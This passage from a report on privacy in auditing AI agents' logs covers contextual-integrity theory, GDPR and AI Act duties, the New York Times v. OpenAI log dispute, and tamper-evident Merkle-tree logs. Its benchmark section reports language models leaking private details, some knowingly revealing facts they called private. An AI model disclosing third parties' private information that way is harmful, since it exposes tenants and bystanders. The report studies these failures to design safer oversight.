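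"For safety purposes" would be too vague a condition for any of these recipients. Nissenbaum makes the same criticism of older privacy codes, which limit data use to a specified purpose but let the collector specify almost any purpose. A written audit question is much harder to interpret so broadly.

### Comparing the audit with older kinds of inspection

There are few settled norms for auditing AI agents, so auditors can borrow from professions that have long inspected other people's records. Financial auditors read a client's invoices and bank statements, including entries about customers who never agreed to it. They commonly work from samples, owe the client confidentiality, and should not use a customer's details for anything else. This is a good precedent for giving an outsider access under strict conditions. However, financial records usually reveal less about people than an agent's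 logs and memory do. A ledger might show that a tenant paid 12 days late, while an agent that reads email might also have stored the tenant's explanation.

Medical-record audits involve facts as private as the chemotherapy. Clinicians or other health staff check charts against standards of care, generally under duties of confidentiality like those of the people who wrote the charts. The office's auditor may have no comparable professional duty, so an office that gave its auditor similar access without imposing one would be following only part of the norm.

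Research ethics review is the closest precedent for handling records about people who can't practically be asked for consent. A committee separate from the research team can allow the use of existing records without each person's consent, typically when the risk is low and asking everyone is impracticable. It also considers whether the researchers need names. A letting office has no such committee, but it could give the decision to someone who doesn't run the audit.

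All three practices allow people's records to be read without their consent and impose conditions on the reader. The justification may be reliable accounts, better care or new knowledge, depending on the practice. Auditing an agent is most like financial audit in its purpose and medical-record audit in its content, which suggests borrowing sampling and auditor independence from financial audit and stricter duties on readers from medical-record audit.

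Prégent (2025), in *Why You Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, would object to judging an audit this way. Under contextual integrity, a norm is trusted because it developed in a particular setting and suits that setting's purposes, so that reason for trusting it is lost when an analyst applies it elsewhere. Prégent's example is Nissenbaum's own comparison of web searches with library catalogue searches, which led Nissenbaum to conclude that search companies should observe confidentiality as strict as librarians'. Prégent replies that an analyst who makes this comparison picks out the similarities between libraries and the web and disregards the differences.

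In the letting office, the objection applies more to the outside evaluator than to the agent. Prégent accepts that an analyst can judge virtual assistants for doctors by the norms that health care had before they arrived. By the same reasoning, existing norms for a clerk who reads tenants' emails can guide the agent's use of them. An outside evaluator who reads the agent's reasoning has no earlier counterpart in the office, so borrowed norms are only suggestions for that role. They still help if the office tests each one against the purposes of renting before adopting it.

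Prégent reports that Nissenbaum conceded in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that it is sometimes impossible to find settled norms with which to compare a new flow. She replied that other theories of privacy do no better in such cases. That is a fair defence of the theory against its rivals, but it doesn't give the letting office an answer.

### Does the theory favour custom?

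*Privacy in Context* calls the comparison with settled norms "inherently conservative". In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) argues that this conservatism can be a problem when technology raises new kinds of moral issues. According to Prégent, in 2003 the legal scholar Lisa Austin raised the related worry that once a society is used to public surveillance, a theory that starts from settled norms cannot explain what is wrong with that surveillance.

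In an audit, the bias towards custom can block useful new oversight, because nobody used to read an office's correspondence to check a piece of software. The theory's second stage deals with this fairly well, since an auditor can show that the new flow of information serves tenants.

Judging an audit by existing norms can also protect a bad practice that has become normal. Suppose that providers read customers' logs for five years and tenants grow used to it. An analyst comparing the practice with settled norms would then find no departure, and might never reach the evaluation that could show the practice is wrong. The standard reply is weaker here because it depends on something having triggered the evaluation. An office can limit the problem by recording, before the agent starts work, how tenants could expect their correspondence to be handled, and by judging later changes against that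 record. It can also review long-standing access on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has complained.

### Who decides which setting governs?

A tenant would say the email belongs to renting a home, while the provider could call it a support log and an evaluator could call it safety research. Different norms apply under each description. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis considers how a neutral judge would choose among such descriptions and concludes that contextual integrity gives the judge too little guidance.

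Diamantis gives the example of Google Search. Supporters of contextual integrity tend to describe Google Search's users as researchers in something like a library. Google might describe them as consumers of its service, and advertisers and website owners would have their own descriptions. Diamantis argues that all of these are in a sense accurate, and that the theory gives no internal reason to prefer the user's description. The later evaluation has a similar problem, because the judge must weigh freedom, efficiency, security and democracy without ranking them.

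Diamantis expects this uncertainty to favour large companies over time. They can afford more lawyers and experts, and they can return to court with a modified practice after each defeat. Practices that survive may become customary, which gives them a presumption in their favour under the theory. A rule based on consent would at least make some cases clear, because a company that never disclosed a practice would have broken the rule. But Diamantis does not defend that rule or any other theory, and acknowledges that the alternatives may be worse.

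Nissenbaum's insistence on social spheres is a partial reply because it stops a provider from creating a new context just by describing its product. It does not settle cases where two real spheres overlap, as renting and research do when a university studies the office's agent. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) report progress on enforcing norms and on explaining how a context's purpose justifies them, but say more work is needed on how contexts form and acquire their purposes.

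An organisation can use the theory to help judge an audit without expecting it to settle the question. Nissenbaum (2007) presented it as a framework for evaluating flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy. To fill in the five parameters, the office must state who will read the tenant's email and on what condition, details that a general privacy policy can leave out. When the norms of two settings conflict, the stricter norm is a sensible default because the tenant cannot take part in the discussion. Someone must still have the authority to decide, and the provider should not hold it alone.

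### Asking people what they expect

Surveys can replace some of the analyst's guesswork. Researchers show people short scenarios, vary one parameter at a time, and ask whether each flow of information is acceptable. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) also translated users' expectations into rules in Datalog, a logic programming language, so that a program could check flows against them.

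Thornton and colleagues mention surveys of this kind about smart homes and chatbots. A survey of chatbot users asks people about a system they chose to use, whereas the letting office needs to know what its tenants expect. The office could describe to tenants an email about illness, and vary who reads it (the office's auditor, the provider, a research group) and under what condition (names removed, one incident only, no copies). Tenants' organisations and experienced letting staff could help write the scenarios. In a 2015 paper, Nissenbaum recommends relying on people who know the field, since they understand its roles and kinds of information better than privacy experts do.

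Surveys show what people expect, but what most people expect can still be unfair. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, found that studies of human-computer interaction mostly use contextual integrity to identify acceptable information flows and rarely evaluate those flows with the full framework. If 80% of tenants accepted the provider's access and 20% feared that a diagnosis would affect their tenancy, the office would still have to ask whether the minority was right.

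### Can a model apply these norms?

The letting office's logs contain 30,000 mentions of outsiders a month, too many for a person to judge one by one. An automated gate, which releases or withholds each record, would probably rely on a language model to recognise what a record contains and who it concerns. Several tests measure parts of that job, but most check whether an agent discloses too much while doing ordinary tasks, which is similar but not identical to deciding what an auditor may see.

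Early results were poor. ConfAIde, a test based on contextual integrity, included meetings in which some people knew a secret and others did not. Mireshghallah, a co-creator of the test, reports in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (2025) that GPT-3.5 revealed secrets 95% of the time and GPT-4 22% of the time. In half of the failures, the model acknowledged that the information was private and revealed it anyway. These models are several years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern is still a reason not to judge a gate by its explanations.

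**Several subjects in one record.** Hussain and colleagues used the 97 scenarios in IDP-Bench to test whether models recognise other people's information. The benchmark extends the usual five parameters. Each scenario has a primary subject and at least one secondary subject, such as the other people in a group chat. Nine questions cover three ascending levels: identifying the parts of the flow, recognising that the information concerns several people, and judging whether to share it. The researchers worded each question in five ways and left out the sentence stating what sharing would reveal about the others.

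The two largest Qwen2.5 models (32 and 72 billion parameters) correctly classified the sharing as inappropriate in 91% to 96% of answers, but identified the secondary subjects in only about 61% to 73%. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher on secondary subjects than on appropriateness, at about 80% and 75%.

A gate for audit records needs both abilities. If the tenant's email mentions a daughter who drives her to hospital, withholding the whole email protects the daughter even if the gate fails to detect the mention of her, but releasing only part of it safely depends on detecting that mention. Hussain and colleagues tested these 2024 models by asking them questions rather than letting them act, so an agent at work might do better or worse.

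CIMemories gives models invented user profiles and a series of tasks, each of which requires some of the stored facts and makes others inappropriate to share. Mireshghallah, who helped build it, reports in a talk that leakage could rise from 0% to 20% over 50 queries. A gate that passes a short trial could therefore still expose a lot of information over a month. The talk does not give rates for each model, so the figure is better evidence that leaks accumulate than of how often any particular product leaks.

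**Facts that become sensitive in combination.** CIMemories supplies the model with finished memories. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemJoin, which lets the agent build them from a series of conversations. Each of MemJoin's 288 invented cases spreads a private fact over several sessions, so that no single session reveals it. In one case, the user is repaying rent arrears through a neighbourhood centre. One session explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is the centre's repayment schedule, two others link the user's next payment to that name, and another gives the date. Later, the user asks for a message telling the letting desk that a payment date has changed. The message does not need to mention the arrears scheme.

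Yang and colleagues ran six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, three times per case. They counted a disclosure when at least two of the three answers tied the service, place and date to the right person. The model disclosed this information in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases when given the memories each system retrieved, in 22.9% when given the full conversations, and in none when given no history. Some systems had lost or failed to retrieve part of the information, so the lower rates with memory do not show that memory is safe. With one system, A-Mem, the model disclosed the fact in 40 cases, including 15 in which it had not done so when given the full conversations.

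The researchers then replaced shared names and identifiers with labels that differed from one passage to the next. In the 207 cases they compared, the service, place and date all stayed visible, but disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. The changing labels made it harder for the model to connect the information to one person.

Consistent codes create a difficulty for auditors, because a code such as "tenant 0417" links a late payment in March to a hospital appointment in May. An approval step that checks each record separately would miss what the two reveal together. The office could use new codes for each audit question, and keep the same code across records only when the question is about the agent's repeated treatment of one person.

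Other protections had mixed results. Removing personal values from A-Mem's memories eliminated the disclosures but cut task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Filtering the answers with a separate model also eliminated them, and completion rose, mainly because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information. A privacy instruction barely lowered A-Mem's disclosure rate, from 13.9% to 13.2%, but roughly halved MemGPT's. Yang and colleagues tested seven small and medium-sized models, with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and found some disclosure with all of them. Because completion rates were low, these numbers may not apply to stronger agents.

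PrivacyChecker comes closest to a working method for deciding which information to release. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* explains that PrivacyChecker prompts a model to list the information flows in a proposed action, fill in the five parameters of each, and decide whether to allow or withhold the information. An organisation can add its own rules, such as keeping phone numbers private. On PrivacyLens, a test of how agents handle private information, PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% with GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% with DeepSeek-R1.

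Microsoft also ran a live version in which OpenAI's o3 used real kinds of tools, such as email. PrivacyChecker reduced leaks from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, and from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three. The baseline already included an instruction to be discreet, so listing the flows reduced leaks more than a general reminder did. The remaining leaks are too frequent for medical information, and they more than doubled with a third tool. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

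### Who should write the rule

Those tests mostly compare a model's judgement with norms the researchers consider clear, but an organisation's access rules are often less obvious. Thornton and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, on 105 invented clinic documents. Each model gave every document a sensitivity category and listed the roles that could receive it. An ordinary program then applied those labels to 2,520 possible requests.

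The models chose the same sensitivity category as the human-written policy for 78% to 86% of documents, but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. With the models' labels, the program wrongly released between 9 and 64 documents and wrongly refused between 26 and 100, counting each request separately. GPT-5.4 made the fewest wrongful releases and the most wrongful refusals. With the human-written labels, the program matched the policy on every request, as expected, because it applies the policy mechanically.

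One person wrote the policy, so some decisions that differ from it may still be reasonable. But the models were also inconsistent. When Thornton and colleagues repeated the labelling five times with identical inputs, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed, depending on the model. Taking a majority vote over the five attempts did not reliably help. In a separate test on 214 flows from court cases about American health-privacy law, the most accurate model classified 87.8% correctly, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

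Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe what a document contains, but an accountable person should decide who may receive it. They suggest that a model draft the descriptive labels and people approve the access rules, but they have not yet tested this. In the letting office, a model would label the tenant's email "health", and a rule written by the office would keep health information from the provider's reviewer.

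This depends on the label being right. In the clinic test, every wrongful release came from the list of roles, not the sensitivity category. If the office derives the permitted readers from the category, an email about chemotherapy that the model labels "payments" will go to the wrong people. At the error rates in the clinic test, between 1,400 and 2,200 of the office's 10,000 monthly records would have the wrong category, although many of those errors would not change who could read the record. The office could have a person check a sample of the labels, and withhold any record that the model labels differently on a second attempt.

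## What the law requires to be kept, disclosed and withheld

The letting office's rule about who reads the tenant's email must also be lawful. The office may be unable to show what its agent did if it keeps too little, and it may break data protection law if it keeps or shares too much. Suppose the office is in Dublin, where two European laws matter most: the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people. An office in London would mainly deal with the UK's version of the GDPR, which is similar in most respects.

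### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout the system's lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events to record.

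Under Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Both articles allow other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, to change that period, so an office can't use the AI Act as a reason to ignore the GDPR. An office that rents its whole agent may control few logs, in which case most of the duty falls on the provider.

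The letting office probably has none of these duties today. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The Act does not list handling email or booking viewings as high-risk uses. It does list assessing people's creditworthiness, so using the agent to score applicants' finances would change the office's position. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses like that one, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

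Because Article 12 concerns events, a log doesn't have to copy everything the agent read. The office could record that the agent opened a particular message at 10:42 and replied a minute later, and leave the text in the mailbox. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors) fall short of Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Recording who delegated a task and who approved the result would reveal more about the clerk but hardly anything more about the tenant.

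The GDPR also gives the office reasons to keep logs. The office is a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a controller must be able to show that it follows the rules. If the agent sends one tenant's reference to another tenant, the office must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the mistake, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice should describe whose data was disclosed and what kind, which is difficult without a log.

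### Limits under the GDPR

The GDPR protects the tenant, the guarantor and the plumber as fully as it protects the clerk who uses the agent. Purpose limitation requires the office to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use the data in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the office considers how the old and new purposes are linked, the setting in which it obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and any safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. An analyst applying contextual integrity would ask similar questions. Data minimisation limits the office to the data it needs for the purpose.

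The provider is a processor while it handles records only on the letting office's instructions and the office decides the purpose. If the provider's staff read the same records for its own safety research, the provider becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The office's contract should therefore state what the provider may use the logs for.

**Private users.** Suppose the tenant has a personal agent that reads her mail, including messages from her daughter. The GDPR exempts people who use data in a purely personal or household activity, so the tenant owes her daughter no formal notice. But in *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a church volunteer who had put colleagues' details on a public website. It also doesn't cover the clerk, who uses an agent for work.

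The provider of the tenant's agent can't rely on her exemption either. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation applies to organisations that provide the means for household activities. A provider that stores the daughter's messages on its servers therefore has duties to her, even though the tenant has none. If the software runs entirely on the tenant's computer and sends the provider nothing, the provider may have no data to be responsible for.

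**Notice.** The tenant wrote to the office herself, so when it collected her data, the office should have told her how it uses the data. Article 14 covers people whose data came from someone else, such as the daughter mentioned in the tenant's email, or a guarantor whose details came from an applicant. The office must tell these people who it is, what data it has about them, where it got the data, why it uses the data and who receives it. It normally has a month at most to do this, and less if it contacts them or passes the data on before then.

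There are four exceptions to Article 14. The office need not give notice if:

- the person already has the information;
- giving it would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose;
- a law expressly provides for obtaining or disclosing the data and protects the person's interests;
- professional secrecy requires the data to stay confidential.

The office has no address for the daughter and would have to collect more data about her to find one, so it has a good case that informing her would take disproportionate effort. Even then, it must protect her interests, for example by publishing the information on its website. The office already writes to guarantors, so it could hardly argue that adding a paragraph is too much work. If an outside evaluator itself becomes a controller, it has the same duties to everyone in the records it receives, including the tenant.

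**Access and erasure.** The tenant can ask for a copy of her data, including what the agent has stored about her in long-term memory. Jarin and colleagues found that a product's visible memory list may leave out much of this, so an office that relies on the list alone may send an incomplete copy. Under Article 15(4), the copy must not adversely affect other people's rights. If the log of the tenant's noise complaint also contains a neighbour's medical history, the office should remove the neighbour's details and send the rest. Under the preamble, controllers should not use other people's rights as a reason to refuse everything.

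The tenant can also ask the office to erase data that it no longer needs or holds unlawfully. The office may refuse so far as it needs the data to meet a legal obligation, such as a retention duty under the AI Act, or to pursue or defend a legal claim. "We might want to audit this one day" is not among the exceptions. If the office erases an entry, it must normally tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, so it needs a list of who received each record. (Erasing text from a log built to expose tampering also takes some technical preparation.)

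The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to its rules on access requests and on legitimate interests in AI, so an office should check which version is in force before relying on these details.

### A legitimate-interests assessment for the audit

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is impractical for an audit of 10,000 tasks that mention about 2,000 people, and the result would be distorted if the people the agent treated worst refused. The office would more likely rely on legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. It would have to have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

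An audit's purpose is specific enough to test if it is "to find out whether the agent breaks the office's written instructions, and to correct it", but not if it is "to support AI safety". In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, gave better threat detection in an information system as an example of a legitimate interest. Checking an agent for misconduct seems a comparable interest, and it also benefits tenants.

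To meet the **necessity** test, the office must ask whether it could learn the same thing with less intrusion. A program can check the recipients of the arrears report without anyone reading a message, so the office can't justify having staff read emails to do this. Staff do need to open some records to find faults that only a reader can recognise, but they can use a random sample, since 1,500 tasks would usually include at least one breach.

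**Balance.** The office then considers what the tenant could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, what harm could follow and which safeguards it has. Because the office decides whether to renew the tenancy, the tenant could lose their home if the wrong person saw a diagnosis. Using an auditor with no role in renewals reduces that risk considerably, as does replacing names with codes, deleting the data early and logging who opened what.

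The table applies the test to four proposals. The results are judgements, and a regulator could disagree with them.

| Proposal | Necessity | Balance | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks the recipients of the arrears report in every task | It uses only the fields that show the breach | Nobody reads a message | Passes |
| The office's auditor reads a random 1,500 tasks, with codes for names | Needed for faults that a program can't recognise | Exposes about 4,500 mentions, with safeguards | Passes, apart from health details |
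| The auditor reads all 10,000 tasks | A sample would answer most questions | Exposes about 29,940 mentions in tasks without a breach | Fails |
| The provider's staff read full records to improve their product | Redacted records of single incidents would often do | Tenants don't expect it and gain little | Fails |

The tenant can object to the audit on grounds of her particular situation. The office would then have to stop using her data for it, unless it showed compelling grounds that override her interests or needed the data for a legal claim. Leaving one tenant out of a random sample would have little effect on the audit's findings, but if many people with complaints objected, the office would underestimate how often its agent treats people badly.

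The tenant's chemotherapy is harder to deal with because it is health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using unless one of a short list of conditions applies. The list includes explicit consent and the need to establish, pursue or defend a legal claim, but not legitimate interests. The legal-claims condition could cover an auditor investigating a disputed deposit, if the tenant's illness is relevant, but it would not cover routine sampling. National law may add other conditions.

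The prohibition still applies when health data is mixed with ordinary correspondence. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that it covers the whole set if an organisation collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them at that point. Even a program that removes the diagnosis has to process it first. The office should therefore keep health details out of the audit log from the start as far as it can, by logging a reference to the email instead of its text. It should also get legal advice on the condition that covers the rest.

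### What the UK regulator has said about agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the ICO said the report was not formal guidance, so it gives the regulator's early views and creates no new duties.

The ICO's main message is that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop, deploy or integrate an agent. It warns that they may define an agent's purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal information than a task needs or infer sensitive facts by accident. It also expects it to be hard to decide who the controller is when several companies supply parts of an agent, and to help people exercise their rights in such a complex system.

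The ICO's examples of poor practice include agents with access to databases they don't need, agents with no clear purpose, and agents that nobody can monitor or stop. An organisation could therefore fall short by monitoring its agent too little or recording too much. The ICO sees much of the solution in design, because the tools and data an agent can reach affect how the law applies. If the letting agent can't open the medical folder, its logs won't contain that folder's files. The ICO planned workshops with industry and consultations during 2026 on new guidance about automated decisions.

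Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not adequately protect the contextual integrity of personal data when an agent works across someone's private and professional life. The GDPR is more useful than the AI Act for the people in the letting office's records.

### *New York Times* v. OpenAI

An organisation that limits its own audits may still have to open its records to an opponent in court. The main example so far is the copyright case the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper and other news publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. OpenAI relies on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether it harms the market for the original.

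The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence and feared that OpenAI was deleting them. In January 2025, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York that it was reluctant to preserve everything, because users had asked for deletion and privacy laws around the world provide for it. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Wang's order of 13 May, nevertheless required OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

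In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer explained that the order covered chats on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and content that businesses sent through OpenAI's API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or businesses with agreements under which OpenAI stored nothing. OpenAI would normally have removed deleted chats within 30 days.

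The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties, which Wang approved in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The parties gave no reason for this exception in the order. It did not apply to accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, so OpenAI had to keep those accounts' logs wherever the requests came from.

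**The order to produce.** The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and the two sides settled on 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search that sample and release only the relevant conversations, while the publishers wanted all of it. Magistrate Judge Wang sided with the publishers in the *Order* of 7 November 2025. She held that OpenAI had not explained why two safeguards were inadequate: its own removal of identifying details from the logs, and a protective order that restricts how the parties use each other's evidence.

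OpenAI (2025) objected that almost everyone in the logs was a stranger to the case and had no chance to oppose the disclosure. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI cited an earlier case about the weight-loss company Noom, in which a judge ordered searches of customers' coaching chats rather than requiring the company to hand over all of them. It also noted that in 2006 two New York Times reporters identified a woman from search queries that AOL had published without names.

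In December, OpenAI (2025) added that removing names, contact details and numbers does not remove private facts, such as a user's finances or immigration status. It proposed using search terms and text matching to find conversations related to the publishers' articles. Software would classify the remaining conversations, and the publishers would receive the results without the text. OpenAI also complained that the court had protected the Times's own chatbot logs from disclosure while ordering the release of strangers' conversations.

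District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the court considered even conversations without any news articles relevant, because they could show how people use ChatGPT and whether its answers compete with the publishers' work. Auditors face a similar question when they try to find out how common a behaviour is. Using OpenAI's classifiers might have settled the publishers' questions while exposing less of users' conversations, but the publishers would have had to trust labels produced by their opponent's software.

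Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect it. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeal court stopped the release of thousands of wiretapped calls because nobody had first separated the relevant ones. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) reports Stein's reply that investigators had recorded those calls secretly and possibly illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. He also held that a court need not order the least burdensome form of disclosure.

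OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data that are not directly relevant. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter to block the reproduction of protected text. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards for the logs in a confidential meeting.

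In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If that is true, a narrower search that exposed users less may have been possible much earlier. OpenAI rejects the accusations and accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). In September, both sides asked for a ruling on the main copyright claims without a full trial. The court had not ruled by 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

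### What carries over to agents

The case concerned logs of people talking to a chatbot. Stein's point about voluntary disclosure applies better to them than to the tenant, who wrote to a letting office and may not know which company's model read her email. An American judge might still reply that she chose to write to a business and that courts regularly order businesses to produce correspondence that names outsiders, but the ruling doesn't settle that question.

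Identifying details are also harder to remove from agent logs than from chats, because the same name appears in many parts of the record. A court that accepts a party's de-identification of chats as adequate would have less reason to accept it for agent logs unless someone had tested how well it worked.

The exemption for Enterprise customers offers the letting office little reassurance. The publishers were interested in what ChatGPT told the public, but if a tenant sues over something an agent did, the office's own logs and the agent's memory are the obvious evidence, and a court could order the office to produce them.

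In the EU, the GDPR applies when a court orders a party to produce evidence containing personal data. The Court of Justice established this in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), where a company in a Swedish building dispute wanted its opponent's register of the people who had worked on a site. The national judge must weigh the interests of the people in the register and consider whether less intrusive evidence, or a version with codes instead of names, would be enough. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its federal rules of procedure limit disclosure to what is relevant and proportionate, and the judge decides how much weight to give the privacy of people outside the case.

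An office can best protect third parties by setting its retention periods before any dispute begins. A court can't order it to produce text that it never logged or has already deleted on its normal schedule. But once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, an American company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it if it doesn't. From then on, the company can't delete a tenant's diagnosis from a relevant log.

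## Building a log that can be verified and opened in part

If the letting office deletes a tenant's diagnosis from its log, an auditor can't tell from the log alone whether somebody removed a private fact or hid the agent's mistake. Auditors therefore want a log that nobody can change unnoticed. Such a log is a bad place for personal data, because entries are hard to remove. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, adds that organisations keep these logs for years and design them for export, so a name recorded in one may reach every later auditor.

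Logs also record secrets by accident. *Soei* (2026) examined one developer's 45 sessions with agents and found 1,326 raw records containing text that looked like passwords or access keys. Nearly all were in the agents' own messages or in the arguments they passed to tools. A second log of the same sessions, filtered before anything was written, contained none. But a filter that recognises the format of access keys can't be relied on to catch private details with no fixed format, such as a sentence about chemotherapy. The office therefore also needs a way to prove what an entry said without storing the private parts in the log.

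### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns any data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Cryptographers have published no practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Since the hash depends on the exact bytes, everyone who computes it must write the data in the same format, with the fields in the same order, to get the same result.

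In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. If a clerk alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one built into entry 501. A clerk who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash. The office must therefore regularly leave a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint, with somebody outside its control, such as the auditor or a timestamping service.

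Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no entry followed it. They also created forks, where an operator shows two versions of the history to different people. Each version was internally consistent, so only comparison with checkpoints published outside the log exposed the forks.

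A chain is awkward for privacy because an auditor who wants to check one entry against a checkpoint needs all the entries after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The log software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root.

In a toy version that can be worked by hand, four entries have the hashes 17, 42, 8 and 63. To combine two hashes, we multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits.

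| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345 | 45 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 8 + 7 × 63 = 465 | 65 |
| Root | 3 × 45 + 7 × 65 = 590 | 90 |

The office gives the auditor the root, 90, in January. In March, the auditor asks about entry 3. The office hands over that entry, the hash of the entry next to it (63), and the combined hash of the other pair (45). The auditor hashes entry 3 and gets 8, combines 8 with 63 to get 65, and combines 45 with 65 to get 90, which matches the root. The entry is therefore the one that was in the log in January, and the auditor has read none of the others. If the office had altered the entry so that its hash became 9, the auditor would have got 68 and then 11. Anybody could invent an entry that fits this toy arithmetic, but no one has a practical way to do so with SHA-256.

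A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels can hold $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, entries, so the office can prove that one entry belongs to a log of that size by supplying 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The log would grow by about a million entries a month if each of the office's 10,000 monthly tasks produced about 100.

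*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that proofs in a log of 10,000 agent actions contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, as the arithmetic predicts. Producing a proof took about 19 milliseconds because the program first loaded every hash in the log. Loading them all made a test with 100,000 entries impractical, so a larger office would need more efficient software, but proof size would not be a problem.

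### Field-tier minimisation

A Merkle tree lets the office open one entry and keep the rest closed. But if the entry for an email contains both the recipient's address and a subject line about chemotherapy, the auditor sees both. In August 2026, Oswal described a way to keep most such details out of the log.

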